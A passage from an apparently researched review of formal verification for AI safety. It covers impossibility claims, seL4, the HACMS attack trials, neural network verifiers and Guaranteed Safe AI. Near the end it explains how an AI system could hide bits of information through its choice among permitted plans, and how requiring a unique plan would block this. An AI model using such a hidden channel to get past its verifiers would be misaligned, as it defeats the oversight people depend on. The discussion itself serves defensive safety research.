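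This is a good argument about testing from the outside, but it does not support the general theorem. The paper defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, so the verifier can read θ and compare it with 0.05. That check is sound, complete and almost instant. Even a verifier that can only run tests needs just one, at *x* = 0.05. An output of 1 shows that θ is below 0.05. The test would reject only one aligned system, the one with θ exactly 0.05. Agarwal's lower bound on the number of mistakes assumes that the boundary between safe and unsafe can depend on where the verifier placed its tests, but a developer fixes the specification before testing.

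The paper also reports an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, which Agarwal trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. A fast, sound verifier, which works with ranges of values, certified boxes covering up to 49 per cent of the square but none of the larger boxes. Agarwal takes this as confirmation of the theorem, but another program could check the whole square exactly in a moment, because the hidden units divide it into at most 529 pieces and the output is linear on each. The verifier failed because of its loose estimates, or perhaps because of the network, which had only 95 per cent accuracy on a grid of points. Agarwal's practical advice is sounder. Anyone making a safety claim should state which of the three properties it gives up, which inputs and error rate it covers, and what it leaves out.

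Gumbau Mezquita's preprint of June 2026 models an AI system's self-modification as a rule that turns one program into the next. No algorithm can decide, for every system that is safe now, whether it will still be safe after its next change. This too follows from Rice's theorem. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate. Asking a more capable AI system to supervise does not help, because somebody would have to verify the supervisor too.

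Gumbau Mezquita also objects to Melo and colleagues' proposal. A theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot from 1950 implies that no procedure can list all the logical statements that are true of every finite structure. A developer can therefore verify one finite machine but cannot use a single method to settle every safety question about all of them. This matters if a system is free to turn itself into any machine. But the developer can require a proof for each new version before it runs, and keep the old version if there is none. A pump's controller could then change its dosing schedule every day without ever exceeding 3.05 milligrams an hour. Its certificate would remain valid, so the objection is too strong as a claim about every system. Gumbau Mezquita reasonably regards programs that carry proofs as sacrificing generality, speed or exactness, but a developer may be willing to accept that.

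### Claims that safe AI is impossible

Two preprints by Jasper Yao make much stronger claims. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that safe machine learning is a logical contradiction. Developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for complex behaviour, but training a system to be safe would require examples that cover every rule, and producing those examples would require the list. This argument assumes that developers can impose a rule only by giving examples of it. But the pump's dose limit is one line long, covers every possible sequence of button presses, and works as a filter without any examples. The argument is stronger for vague rules such as "avoid harm", which nobody has yet written down in full.

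The paper supports the contradiction with five further arguments. One is that safe systems have *measure zero* among all possible systems, so a system chosen at random would almost certainly be unsafe. But developers don't choose systems at random, and this argument doesn't show that they can't build a safe one deliberately. Another argument is that verification is *coNP-complete*, which means it probably takes exponential time in the worst case. Every coNP-complete problem is decidable, so this argument is about computing time and cannot show that safety is logically impossible.

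Yao also argues that society will tolerate less risk as AI systems become more capable, so the permitted error tends to zero. Even if this is right, the error reaches zero only in the limit of infinite capability, and any actual system would still be allowed some error, like the FAA's one in a billion per flight hour. The paper's most sweeping claim is that no AI system can ever be safety-critical in the engineering sense, because safety engineers must list every way a system can fail. This is hard to reconcile with one of the three choices the paper offers developers, which is to limit AI systems to a level of capability at which verification is feasible. The other two are to accept some risk or to look for new approaches to safety.

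In *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, Yao (2025) claims that any useful neural network must fail catastrophically. A *universal approximator* is a family of functions, such as neural networks of unlimited size, that can come as close as required to any continuous function. Yao uses "catastrophe" to mean a large change in a system's output after a small change in its input, whether or not anyone is harmed. This definition covers an alarm that sounds as soon as a dose crosses the limit, but not a pump that steadily delivers a lethal dose.

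The proof has serious problems even on this definition. It relies on a theorem by Hassler Whitney, which Yao reads as showing that almost every smooth function has singularities densely packed throughout its domain. Whitney's theorem on maps from one plane to another shows nearly the reverse, that a typical smooth map has singularities only along curves. The paper also treats the boundaries between the linear pieces of a network as catastrophes, but the output changes slope at these boundaries without jumping. A universal approximator can imitate badly behaved functions, but it can also imitate a constant, so this flexibility does not show that any particular network behaves badly.

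Yao derives corollaries from the theorem, including that automated safety verification is impossible and that any AI system able to solve the alignment problem must be unaligned. These corollaries depend on the assumption that a verifier must also be a universal approximator. The verifier in Agarwal's experiment, however, was an ordinary program that calculated ranges of values, and it proved a bound on a neural network's output for every point in almost half of the square.

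## Machine-checked proofs about software and neural networks

A checker that sometimes rejects safe programs can still approve others. Programmers have proved strong properties of some substantial software. In a *machine-checked proof*, somebody writes the argument in a formal language, and a program confirms that every step follows from earlier ones.

A simplified drug pump, which delivers only boluses, shows how such a proof can cover endlessly many cases. Let *total* be the number of milligrams delivered so far in the current hour. The software responds to each button press with one instruction:

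*if total + bolus ≤ 3.05, deliver the bolus and add it to total*

If total is at most 3.05 before a press, it is at most 3.05 afterwards, because the instruction changes it only after checking that the new value is within the limit. Total starts at zero, so no sequence of presses can push it over the limit. Programmers use the word *invariant* for a condition that every step preserves.

### An operating-system kernel

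seL4 is a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and keeps other programs apart. The 2009 version had 8,700 lines of code in the language C and 600 lines of assembly code. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved the *functional correctness* of the C code, which means that it always behaves as a detailed specification requires. One consequence is that the kernel never crashes, provided that the proof's assumptions hold.

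The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract one specifies what each request from a program should achieve, but not how. The next adds data structures and algorithms, and the last is the C code. Klein and colleagues proved that the lower two each allow only behaviour that the one above allows. About 80 per cent of the properties they proved were about preserving invariants. For example, the kernel keeps a list of tasks waiting to run, and each entry has to point to its neighbours. Any instruction that writes to memory could corrupt this list, so they had to prove that none does.

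Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports that 200,000 lines of proof cover 7,500 lines of C, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. The project took about 25 person-years, including research and new tools. To simplify the proof, the designers considered only single-processor computers, and they switched off interrupts during most of the kernel's work because it is much harder to prove anything about tasks that can interrupt each other at any moment.

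The original proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler, the assembly code and the code that starts the machine were all correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues later proved, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, that the binary code the processor runs correctly implements the C code. They therefore no longer had to assume that the compiler was correct, but they still had to assume that the processor was.

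### Verified vehicles under attack

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested whether such proofs keep attackers out. DARPA gave professional testers six weeks with several vehicles, their documentation and their source code. The testers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could connect to a small quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

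Researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software and proved that it was free of memory errors, such as writing past the end of a storage area, which attackers often exploit. They also proved that the quadcopter ignores any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials. The testers spent another six weeks on the new version, again with full access to the source code, and could not break in.

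In the next, harder trial, the researchers used seL4 to divide one of the quadcopter's computers into two compartments. One held verified software, including everything that communicated with the ground, and the other held Linux and an unverified camera program. The researchers gave the testers full control of the Linux compartment. While the quadcopter was flying, the testers destroyed the camera program, but they could not get out of the compartment or disrupt the flight. They also failed with an uncrewed Boeing helicopter set up in a similar way.

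Six weeks had been enough for the testers to find serious weaknesses in the original software, so six weeks of failed attacks are evidence, though not proof, that the system is secure. The rules excluded attacks that targeted the hardware or needed physical access. Jamming the radio could still have stopped messages from arriving.

The proofs also protected the operator more than anyone else. One showed that the motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that reaches the quadcopter. An operator who wanted to fly it into a crowd would have had the right credentials, and the software would have carried out the commands. Protecting bystanders requires a different specification. In the last phase, the researchers added a verified monitor that overrides other commands to keep the vehicle inside a set area.

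### Where the bugs were

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues found 16 bugs in three systems that other researchers had verified. Each system stores copies of the same data on several servers, and the copies have to stay consistent even when messages get lost.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed if a request arrived in pieces |
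| Verification tools | 3 | An operating-system signal could make a tool approve an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification did not require that a repeated request take effect only once |

Some of the consequences were serious. On one system, a user could hide a second command inside the text of a request, causing the server to answer later requests incorrectly. On another, the servers' algorithm had been proved correct for a reliable network, but the programmers had sent the updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. If a duplicate of an old update arrived late, it could overwrite a newer one.

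Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the *protocols*, the rules by which the servers coordinate, although they looked specifically for them during a search of more than eight months. Mature systems without proofs have many such bugs. Finding none is what one would expect if the proofs were valid. The proofs had ruled out any disagreement between the verified code and its specification, so the remaining faults had to be in the specification, the tools or the assumptions. For the same reason, the pump with a double-strength vial could give an overdose without a software fault.

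The connecting code was typically only a few hundred lines long, so it was easy to test thoroughly once people knew where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool to do this, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. However, they studied only three research prototypes and excluded faults in the operating system and hardware, so the true number of failed assumptions may be higher.

CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, shows the same pattern. Fisher and colleagues report that the computer scientist John Regehr tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and had reported 325 bugs by 2011. The CompCert bugs were in an unverified part of the compiler and in its model of the hardware. In six years of processor time, the tests found no case where the verified part produced wrong code. The seL4 project also still tests its kernel, partly to check code that the proof assumes is correct.

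### Proofs written by AI

Cost has been a major obstacle to verifying more software. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. AI could lower the cost, and proofs are unusually safe to request from an unreliable AI system because a correct checker rejects any invalid step, regardless of who wrote it. Even a deceptive model could not get a false theorem accepted. Klein and colleagues note that the theorem prover they used can also export its proofs to a small, simple checker, which is much easier to trust than the system that found the proof.

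*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) surveys early results. One system, VeriStruct, verified nearly all the functions in 11 data-structure modules, such as linked lists and hash maps. Another system, trained on AI-generated specifications and proofs filtered by an automatic test, had 3.6 times the proof accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 language model that was given no examples. Most of this evidence comes from benchmark problems rather than large working systems. Some of it comes from models that are now old, so it probably understates what current models can do.

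If proofs become easy to produce, most of the remaining difficulty will be in the specification. Lahiri calls the distance between what a user means and what a program does the *intent gap*. Suppose a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. She might want 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number removed. An AI system could write either program and prove it correct, but the proof would not show which one she meant.

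Experts can miss errors in specifications too. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common, and expert reviewers rated it "strong". It required the result to contain only elements found in both lists, with no duplicates. A program that always returns an empty list meets both conditions. The specification should also have required the result to include every element found in both lists.

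An automatic test found this error. It takes examples of correct input and output, checks that the specification accepts them, then changes the outputs and checks that the specification rejects the altered versions. But somebody has to supply the examples, and Lahiri argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right. A system called TiCoder therefore looks for inputs for which candidate programs give different results and asks the user which result she wants. In a study of 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40 to 84 per cent.

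This method works because a user can quickly see whether a short list is what she wanted, but it is harder for her to tell whether a specification of harmless behaviour covers everything that matters to people she has never met. The method also doesn't prevent misuse, because a fraudster can approve the examples that suit him and receive a program that provably does what he wants. Specifications for AI agents are often incomplete from the start. *Agents as Software* (2026) describes agents' programming model as "implicit, probabilistic, and only partially specified" and argues that developers should begin by writing specifications for agents.

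### Bounding the output of a neural network

A neural network is also a program, but training sets the numbers that determine its behaviour, and it has no readable instructions that a programmer could attach invariants to. Most verifiers instead calculate which outputs are possible for a given range of inputs.

Many networks consist of weighted sums and a function called *relu*, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Consider a tiny network with one input:

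*y = relu(x + 1) − relu(x), where x is between −1 and 1*

The simplest method, *interval arithmetic*, tracks the lowest and highest value of each part. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. The lower bound is sound but loose, because it combines the smallest first term, which needs x = −1, with the largest second term, which needs x = 1. If the specification requires y to be at least 0, the verifier cannot approve the network, even though it is safe.

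Splitting the problem at x = 0 gives the exact range of y, which is 0 to 1. When x is negative, the second term is zero and y = x + 1, which lies between 0 and 1. When x is zero or more, y = (x + 1) − x = 1. The verifier has to simplify the formula in each case, because interval arithmetic alone would still give 0 to 2 when x is zero or more.

Each relu whose input can be either positive or negative may require another split, and k splits can produce 2ᵏ cases. Ten produce 1,024 cases and 300 produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Modern verifiers try to avoid most of them by enclosing each relu between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, relu(x) is never below the line x and never above the line (x + 1)/2. Substituting these lines into the formula shows that

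*(x + 1)/2 ≤ y ≤ 1*

and since (x + 1)/2 is never negative here, y is between 0 and 1. This gives the exact range with no splits, but only because the lower line was a good choice. The line 0 is also never above relu(x), and using it would have given an upper bound of 2. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good lines automatically and splits only when the bounds are still too loose, an approach called *branch and bound*.

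### NP-completeness and collision avoidance

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a specification is *NP-complete*. Checking a violation is quick, but every known method of finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. Unlike the halting problem, the question is decidable because networks are finite. A complete verifier may still run out of time.

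The difficulty is that a relu network can encode logic puzzles. In 3-SAT, the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c", is true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, relu(c − a − b) is 1 when this clause is false and 0 when it is true. A network can add up one such term for each clause, so the sum is zero only if every clause is true. The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, but relu(x) − relu(2x − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive everywhere between them, so a second output can add up this term for each input and be zero only if every input is 0 or 1. A verifier that could quickly determine whether both outputs are ever zero at once could quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle, and 3-SAT is NP-complete.

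Worst-case results can overstate how hard a problem is in practice. Deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied is also NP-complete in general, but Fisher and colleagues report that the best program of 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 competition problems, while the best program of 2011 took 40 seconds on the same machine.

Katz and colleagues tried their method on ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units, five inputs describing the positions and movements of the aircraft, and five outputs that score the possible advice. A property to check might be that a network never advises flying straight on when another aircraft is close ahead. The researchers checked ten properties of this kind. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and some never finished. Each network has only about 13,000 parameters,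 but the properties cover whole regions of possible encounters, so they are closer to safety requirements than most of the properties checked in later work.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared neural network verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 3,618 problems. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The largest network had 138 million parameters.

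| Network | Parameters | Specification | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a region gets the same label | 20 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Scores satisfy a rule over a range of encounters | 116 seconds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label survives tiny changes to a picture | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Label survives small changes to a picture | 100 seconds |
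| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them | 20 minutes on average |

α,β-CROWN won, as it had done the year before according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A separate run of this tool shows how far such methods reach. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six image classifiers specifically to be easy to verify, then gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems. It settled 95 per cent of them, but the unsettled 5 per cent used up about 35 days of computing time.

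Making the classifiers verifiable also made them less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, at best 66 per cent of the pictures could be proved to be classified correctly under any change of up to 2 steps out of 255 in each colour value. For changes of up to 8 steps, the best figure was about 35 per cent, and the classifiers got only about 57 per cent of unaltered pictures right.

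Even the largest network in the competition is small compared with a frontier model. Most developers no longer publish the sizes of their models, but GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,300 times as many as VGGNet-16. The gap is larger for *transformers*, the type of network behind current language models. The competition's vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, and GPT-3 has about 2.3 million times as many. Their designers had also simplified these vision transformers to make verification feasible.

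Parameter counts, however, are only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. Changing one pixel of a picture may affect few relu units in a large network, while changing every pixel may force many splits in a smaller network. Difficulty also depends on how the network is written. The tool Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify, partly by creating more units that can switch between zero and positive. For example, replacing x with relu(x) − relu(−x) leaves the value unchanged but adds two such units. Conversely, a developer could try to train networks that need few splits, as Kaulen did.

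### Mistakes in verifiers and rounding errors

Verifiers are programs and can be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, but nobody knows the right answer to most problems in advance. If two tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if the tool supplies an input that triggers it. A tool that wrongly approves a network may therefore escape a penalty if no other tool finds such an input. To catch these mistakes, the competition includes some problems with known answers, including networks built from 3-SAT puzzles, and others with deliberately hidden violations.

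The second-placed tool, vibecheck, was new, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, mostly using Anthropic's Opus 4.8. This is impressive evidence that AI can write verification software. But the tool's approvals are weaker evidence of safety than an AI-written proof that a small checker has accepted, because a user who relies on them has to trust the tool's code.

Even a correct method can fail because of rounding. Many verifiers model arithmetic as exact, while computers store numbers with limited precision. In exact arithmetic, the tiny network above gives y = 1 whenever x is between 0 and 1, so a verifier can prove that y is never below 1 for these inputs. But if a computer uses ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers and x is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006, it rounds x + 1 to exactly 1. It then subtracts x and gets about 0.99999994, which violates the specification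 even though the theorem is true in exact arithmetic.

An error this small rarely matters unless a tiny difference decides between two actions, such as giving a bolus and refusing it. An adversary can search for inputs on the boundary between the two. Results can also vary between computers, because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding.

Earlier competitions allowed for rounding by accepting violations that met the specification's conditions only approximately, so one tool could prove a network safe while another received credit for showing that it was unsafe. In 2026 the organisers required inputs to satisfy the conditions exactly and ran every claimed violation on the same version of the same software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in cases very close to the boundary still depends on the software. Better options for a developer are to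 use a verifier that accounts for rounding, or to prove a stricter limit than she needs, with a margin larger than the greatest possible rounding error.

### What stability leaves out

In more than half of the competition's problems, the task is to determine whether a network gives the same answer after a small change to its input. The class of environments M in the general form of a guarantee is then often a small region around a single picture. For the vision transformers, each colour value changes by at most one step out of 255. In another set of problems, an indoor camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof for one picture does not apply to the next. The transformers also misclassify about four in ten unaltered pictures.

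Stability can still prevent some harm. An attacker might alter a road sign slightly so that a car misreads it. A proof could rule this out for a given photograph and changes up to a given size, but the attacker could make a larger change or choose a different sign.

The sentence classifiers come closest to the harms people fear from chatbots. One network recognises when a user asks whether she is talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical questions. For each sentence, the researchers generated variations with the same meaning, used a separate language model to turn them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. They then used a verifier to try to prove that the classifier labels every point in the box correctly. A new phrasing might fall outside the box, and nobody has verified the language model that produces the numbers. Even a perfect classifier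 would only identify the question, and another system would have to answer it.

A few of the other problems, such as the ACAS Xu rules and limits on the flow of electricity through a power grid, concern what a network does rather than how stable it is. These networks are small, and their outputs have a clear physical meaning. A stability proof for a learned pump controller could show that a slight error in a sensor reading changes the dose by at most 1 per cent, but if the original dose was lethal, the altered one probably would be too.

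## Proofs about effects in the world

A proof that a controller never exceeds a dose limit does not establish what the drug does to the patient. To prove that the patient keeps breathing, a developer has to extend the proof from the controller's output to its effects, which requires a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues call a family of methods that attempt this *Guaranteed Safe AI*. They intend these methods for systems so capable that tests alone could not show them to be safe.

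### Model, specification and verifier

Typically, the AI system proposes an action or a plan rather than acting on the world directly, and a verifier uses a world model to check whether the consequences would satisfy a specification. The verifier does not need to know how the system arrived at the proposal.

The formal definition has four parts. A *policy* gives a probability for each action the system might take next, based on everything it has observed and done so far. The world model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what might happen next. The specification gives each combination of policy and world model a score between 0 and 1, such as the highest probability of an overdose under any distribution in the set. The verifier computes or estimates this score, and the system qualifies if the score falls within a permitted range.

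The world model returns a set of distributions because some uncertainty cannot be assigned probabilities. An engineer who has tested thousands of valves can estimate how often one sticks, but nobody can estimate how likely a particular visitor is to press the button. The model therefore includes every pattern of presses without ranking them by likelihood. Economists call this second kind of uncertainty *Knightian uncertainty*, after Frank Knight.

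Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative result |
| 1 | Trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Judgements of a panel of people | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, compared with human-made ones | Natural language that an AI system interprets | Standard tests |
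| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | Logical rules that use neural networks to recognise human concepts | Automated search for failures from outside |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world | Rules that AI writes and people audit part by part | Automated search that also uses internal states |
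| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where failures seem most likely |
| 8 | | | The same, with a formula for how much remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | Sound bound on the probability of failure, or a proof |
| 10 | | | Proof short enough for a person to read and check |

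They hold that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. But a good verifier cannot make up for a poor world model. A proof from a level 10 verifier about a level 1 world model, which is a learned simulator, would establish only that the simulator predicts no harm, and such simulators can make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. At level 5 of the world-model scale, where there is no world model, a proof can cover only what the system itself does, such as how much fluid the software instructs the pump to deliver.

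A specification for a whole system can be easier to write than one for its parts. Nobody can formally define what a car's vision network should report for every picture of a pedestrian, but an engineer can define a collision. Similarly, a model of the world may be simpler than the AI system that acts in it, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

### Vague models that leave nothing out

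No model matches the world exactly, but an *over-approximation* is enough for a guarantee. This is a model that includes everything that can happen, and perhaps some things that cannot. If nothing in the model violates the specification, nothing in the real world will either.

Suppose that the pump never delivers more than 3.05 milligrams in any hour. A pharmacologist may not know exactly how fast a patient's body clears the drug, but may know that it clears at least 20 per cent of what is there every hour. Of the drug that arrived in the past hour, at most 3.05 milligrams remain. Of the drug that arrived in the hour before that, at most 80 per cent of 3.05 milligrams remain, and so on. If the patient had none of the drug in her body at the start, the total can never exceed

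*3.05 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + ...) = 3.05 / 0.2 = 15.25 milligrams*

The bound holds however long the treatment lasts, although this model does not predict how much of the drug is in the patient's body at any moment. The nurse does not need an exact starting measurement. If the patient already had at most 2 milligrams in her body, the bound rises to 17.25.

A more precise model can give a less reliable bound. If an engineer treats an average clearance rate of 30 per cent an hour as exact, the same calculation gives a bound of 10.17 milligrams. A patient who clears only 20 per cent an hour can exceed that bound, even though the calculation is correct.

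When the model is vague, the verifier rejects some safe systems. Suppose that more than 12 milligrams is dangerous, and that a certain patient clears 40 per cent an hour. She can never have more than 7.63 milligrams in her body, but a verifier whose model specifies only the 20 per cent minimum cannot approve the pump for her. A model in which anything might happen is always an over-approximation, but it cannot be used to prove anything about the patient.

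The minimum also has to be right. If a patient with failing kidneys clears only 5 per cent of the drug an hour, it could build up to 61 milligrams.

### Errors that accumulate

Dalrymple and colleagues' bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ, which allows for errors in the world model, holds because a proof relative to the model covers every run in which the model is right at all n steps. If the chance of an error at each step is at most ε, given that there has been none so far, the model is right at the first two steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)², and so on. With an error probability of 0.0001 and 10,000 steps, this gives

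*(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37*

A proof that a policy is safe for 10,000 steps therefore supports only about a 37 per cent probability of safety, even though the model is right 99.99 per cent of the time. The true probability may be much higher, because many model errors do no harm, but the proof does not show this. A controller that makes ten decisions a second takes 10,000 steps in less than 17 minutes. The developer would have to reduce the error probability to about one in a million per step to raise the assurance to 99 per cent over those 10,000 steps.

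The result also depends on how the errors are related. If the model is always wrong about one patient in 10,000 and always right about everybody else, the chance of an error is 0.0001 at the first step and zero afterwards if the first step went well. The assurance therefore stays at 99.99 per cent however long the treatment lasts. But if 0.0001 is the overall error rate at each step and no run ever contains two errors, the chances over 10,000 steps add up to 1. Every run then contains an error, and the proof gives no assurance. The developer therefore needs evidence about how errors cluster as well as how common they are.

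One remedy is to verify a policy for a short period of operation and require a new proof before it continues. A proof for 100 steps supports a probability of 0.99, but over a hundred such periods the probability falls back to 0.37 unless somebody finds and corrects the model's errors in between. Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore add a runtime monitor, which compares what happens with what the model predicts, and a backup system that takes over if they disagree. If the monitor catches nine errors in ten before they can do harm, the error probability per step falls to 0.00001, and the probability over 10,000 steps rises to about 0.90.

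### Proofs from the laws of physics

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the more ambitious proposal that every program on powerful hardware should be *proof-carrying code*, which comes with a proof that it meets its specification. The hardware would check the proof and run nothing without one. Secure chips would enforce similar rules, called *provable contracts*, on physical machines. If a terrorist group wanted to spread an engineered virus, the design software would not design it without a proof that it was safe for humans, and the DNA synthesiser would not make it without one. The drones meant to spread it would not fly.

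AI systems would write the programs and the proofs, while people would keep control of the specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro expect the programs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. Networks would discover useful algorithms, and other AI tools would translate these into ordinary code. Tegmark and Omohundro expect the translation to lose little performance, but this is a conjecture. They suggest testing such tools by recovering a sorting algorithm from a network that has learned to sort lists, which is much easier than translating a language model.

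Tegmark and Omohundro argue that mathematical proof of safety is probably the only way to control a superintelligent system. Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since computers have a finite number of states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that any safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a sufficiently powerful AI system may find a way to do so.

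This is true of a complete description of a finite machine, but it does not show that the lack of a known proof is dangerous. Even if no violation exists, the shortest proof might have to go through every state of the computer, and there are so many that nobody would ever find it. Descriptions of the physical world are also incomplete, so a proof may be lacking only because the description is too vague. The patient who clears 40 per cent of the drug an hour is safe, but nobody can prove it from the axiom that she clears at least 20 per cent.

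Extending proofs down to the hardware addresses a weakness, since attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips. Tegmark and Omohundro would treat each device as an approximate computation, bound its error, and add sensors that erase secret keys when somebody tampers with the device. They concede that an adversary with enough energy can probably destroy any hardware, and that an attacker could disable a device by triggering its self-destruct features.

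Computing the behaviour of a whole machine from its elementary particles would take far too long, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building the proof in layers, as physicists do when they model a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who objects that such a proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate within known limits, and that the specification can require the system to stay within them. This is a good reply, but they acknowledge a harder problem in a footnote. Even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that also depends on initial conditions, such as what human cells contain.

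### The dispute over DNA synthesis

A DNA synthesiser builds DNA from a sequence a customer supplies. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI agent that would verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound. A guarantee that covered only a list of known pathogens would miss a new virus. The agent's world model would have to relate the structure of molecules to disease.

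Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that nobody will be able to prove such a claim in the near term. To predict precisely how a new virus would affect a person, a program would have to simulate years of activity in the whole body. According to Dickson, a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. The program would also need far more detailed measurements of the body than anyone can take. As a comparison, Dickson notes that engineers formally verified the software of the Perseverance Mars lander without proving that the lander would reach the ground safely.

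*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* treats this essay and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* as the most substantial critiques of the framework. It replies to Dickson that a guarantee needs an over-approximation of biology, not a precise prediction. To show that a virus cannot infect humans, a program could pair every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model each pair within a tiny patch of cell membrane. If no viral protein could get the virus into a cell, the virus would not be infectious. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, a typical drawback of over-approximation.

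Modelling each pair of viral and human proteins separately answers the objection that a guarantee requires simulating a whole body. If a virus had 10 proteins and human cells had 5,000 on their surfaces, this would take 50,000 small models instead of one enormous one. But the small models would have to be extremely reliable. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of missing a dangerous interaction, the chance of missing at least one could be as high as 5 per cent. An adversary could also search for sequences on which the models fail.

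The list of interactions would have to be complete too. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the surface of cells, so a model that covered only interactions between proteins could miss a real interaction, and would then not be an over-approximation. A sequence can also do harm without producing an infectious virus, for example by coding for a toxin, and Dalrymple and colleagues' specification covers toxic substances. According to the reply, its wider plan for biological defence, which includes a stock of antibody designs against dangerous proteins, is too hard for current capabilities.

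Dickson also accuses advocates of promising a failure rate of zero. The reply points out that the framework allows weaker guarantees, such as a chance of at most 1 per cent that a component gets too hot. The accusation therefore doesn't apply to Dalrymple and colleagues, but Tegmark and Omohundro do promise that some harms will be "provably impossible". The reply also argues that a model can use bounds on initial conditions instead of complete measurements. A bound works for the patient with at most 2 milligrams of the drug in her body, but only because somebody knows that limit.

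Dalrymple and colleagues also defend world models more generally. They argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models should be possible too. This is not convincing, because a verifier needs a model that covers everything the system might do, whereas a planner has to predict only the results of the plan it chooses and can choose one whose results are easy to predict.

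The reply's example of a successful physical model has a similar weakness. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, and the robot could beat most people. This shows that a simple model can be useful, but, as the reply acknowledges, nobody had proved a bound on the model's error.

The reply is stronger on deception. Critics worry that an AI system could hide something harmful in a plan that passes verification. If 1,024 plans meet the specification, the system can send ten bits of information through its choice of plan. The reply suggests requiring a proof that only one plan meets the specification. The system could then only submit that plan or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. The same rule would prevent a pump controller from choosing the most dangerous permitted schedule, but the developer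 would have to write a specification that only one schedule meets, and that schedule would have to be safe.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about scope. The reply recommends the framework for non-chaotic areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. Dickson's doubts about guarantees against misinformation therefore still hold, but his argument against cautious bounds on physical systems is too strong.

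### Many theories instead of one

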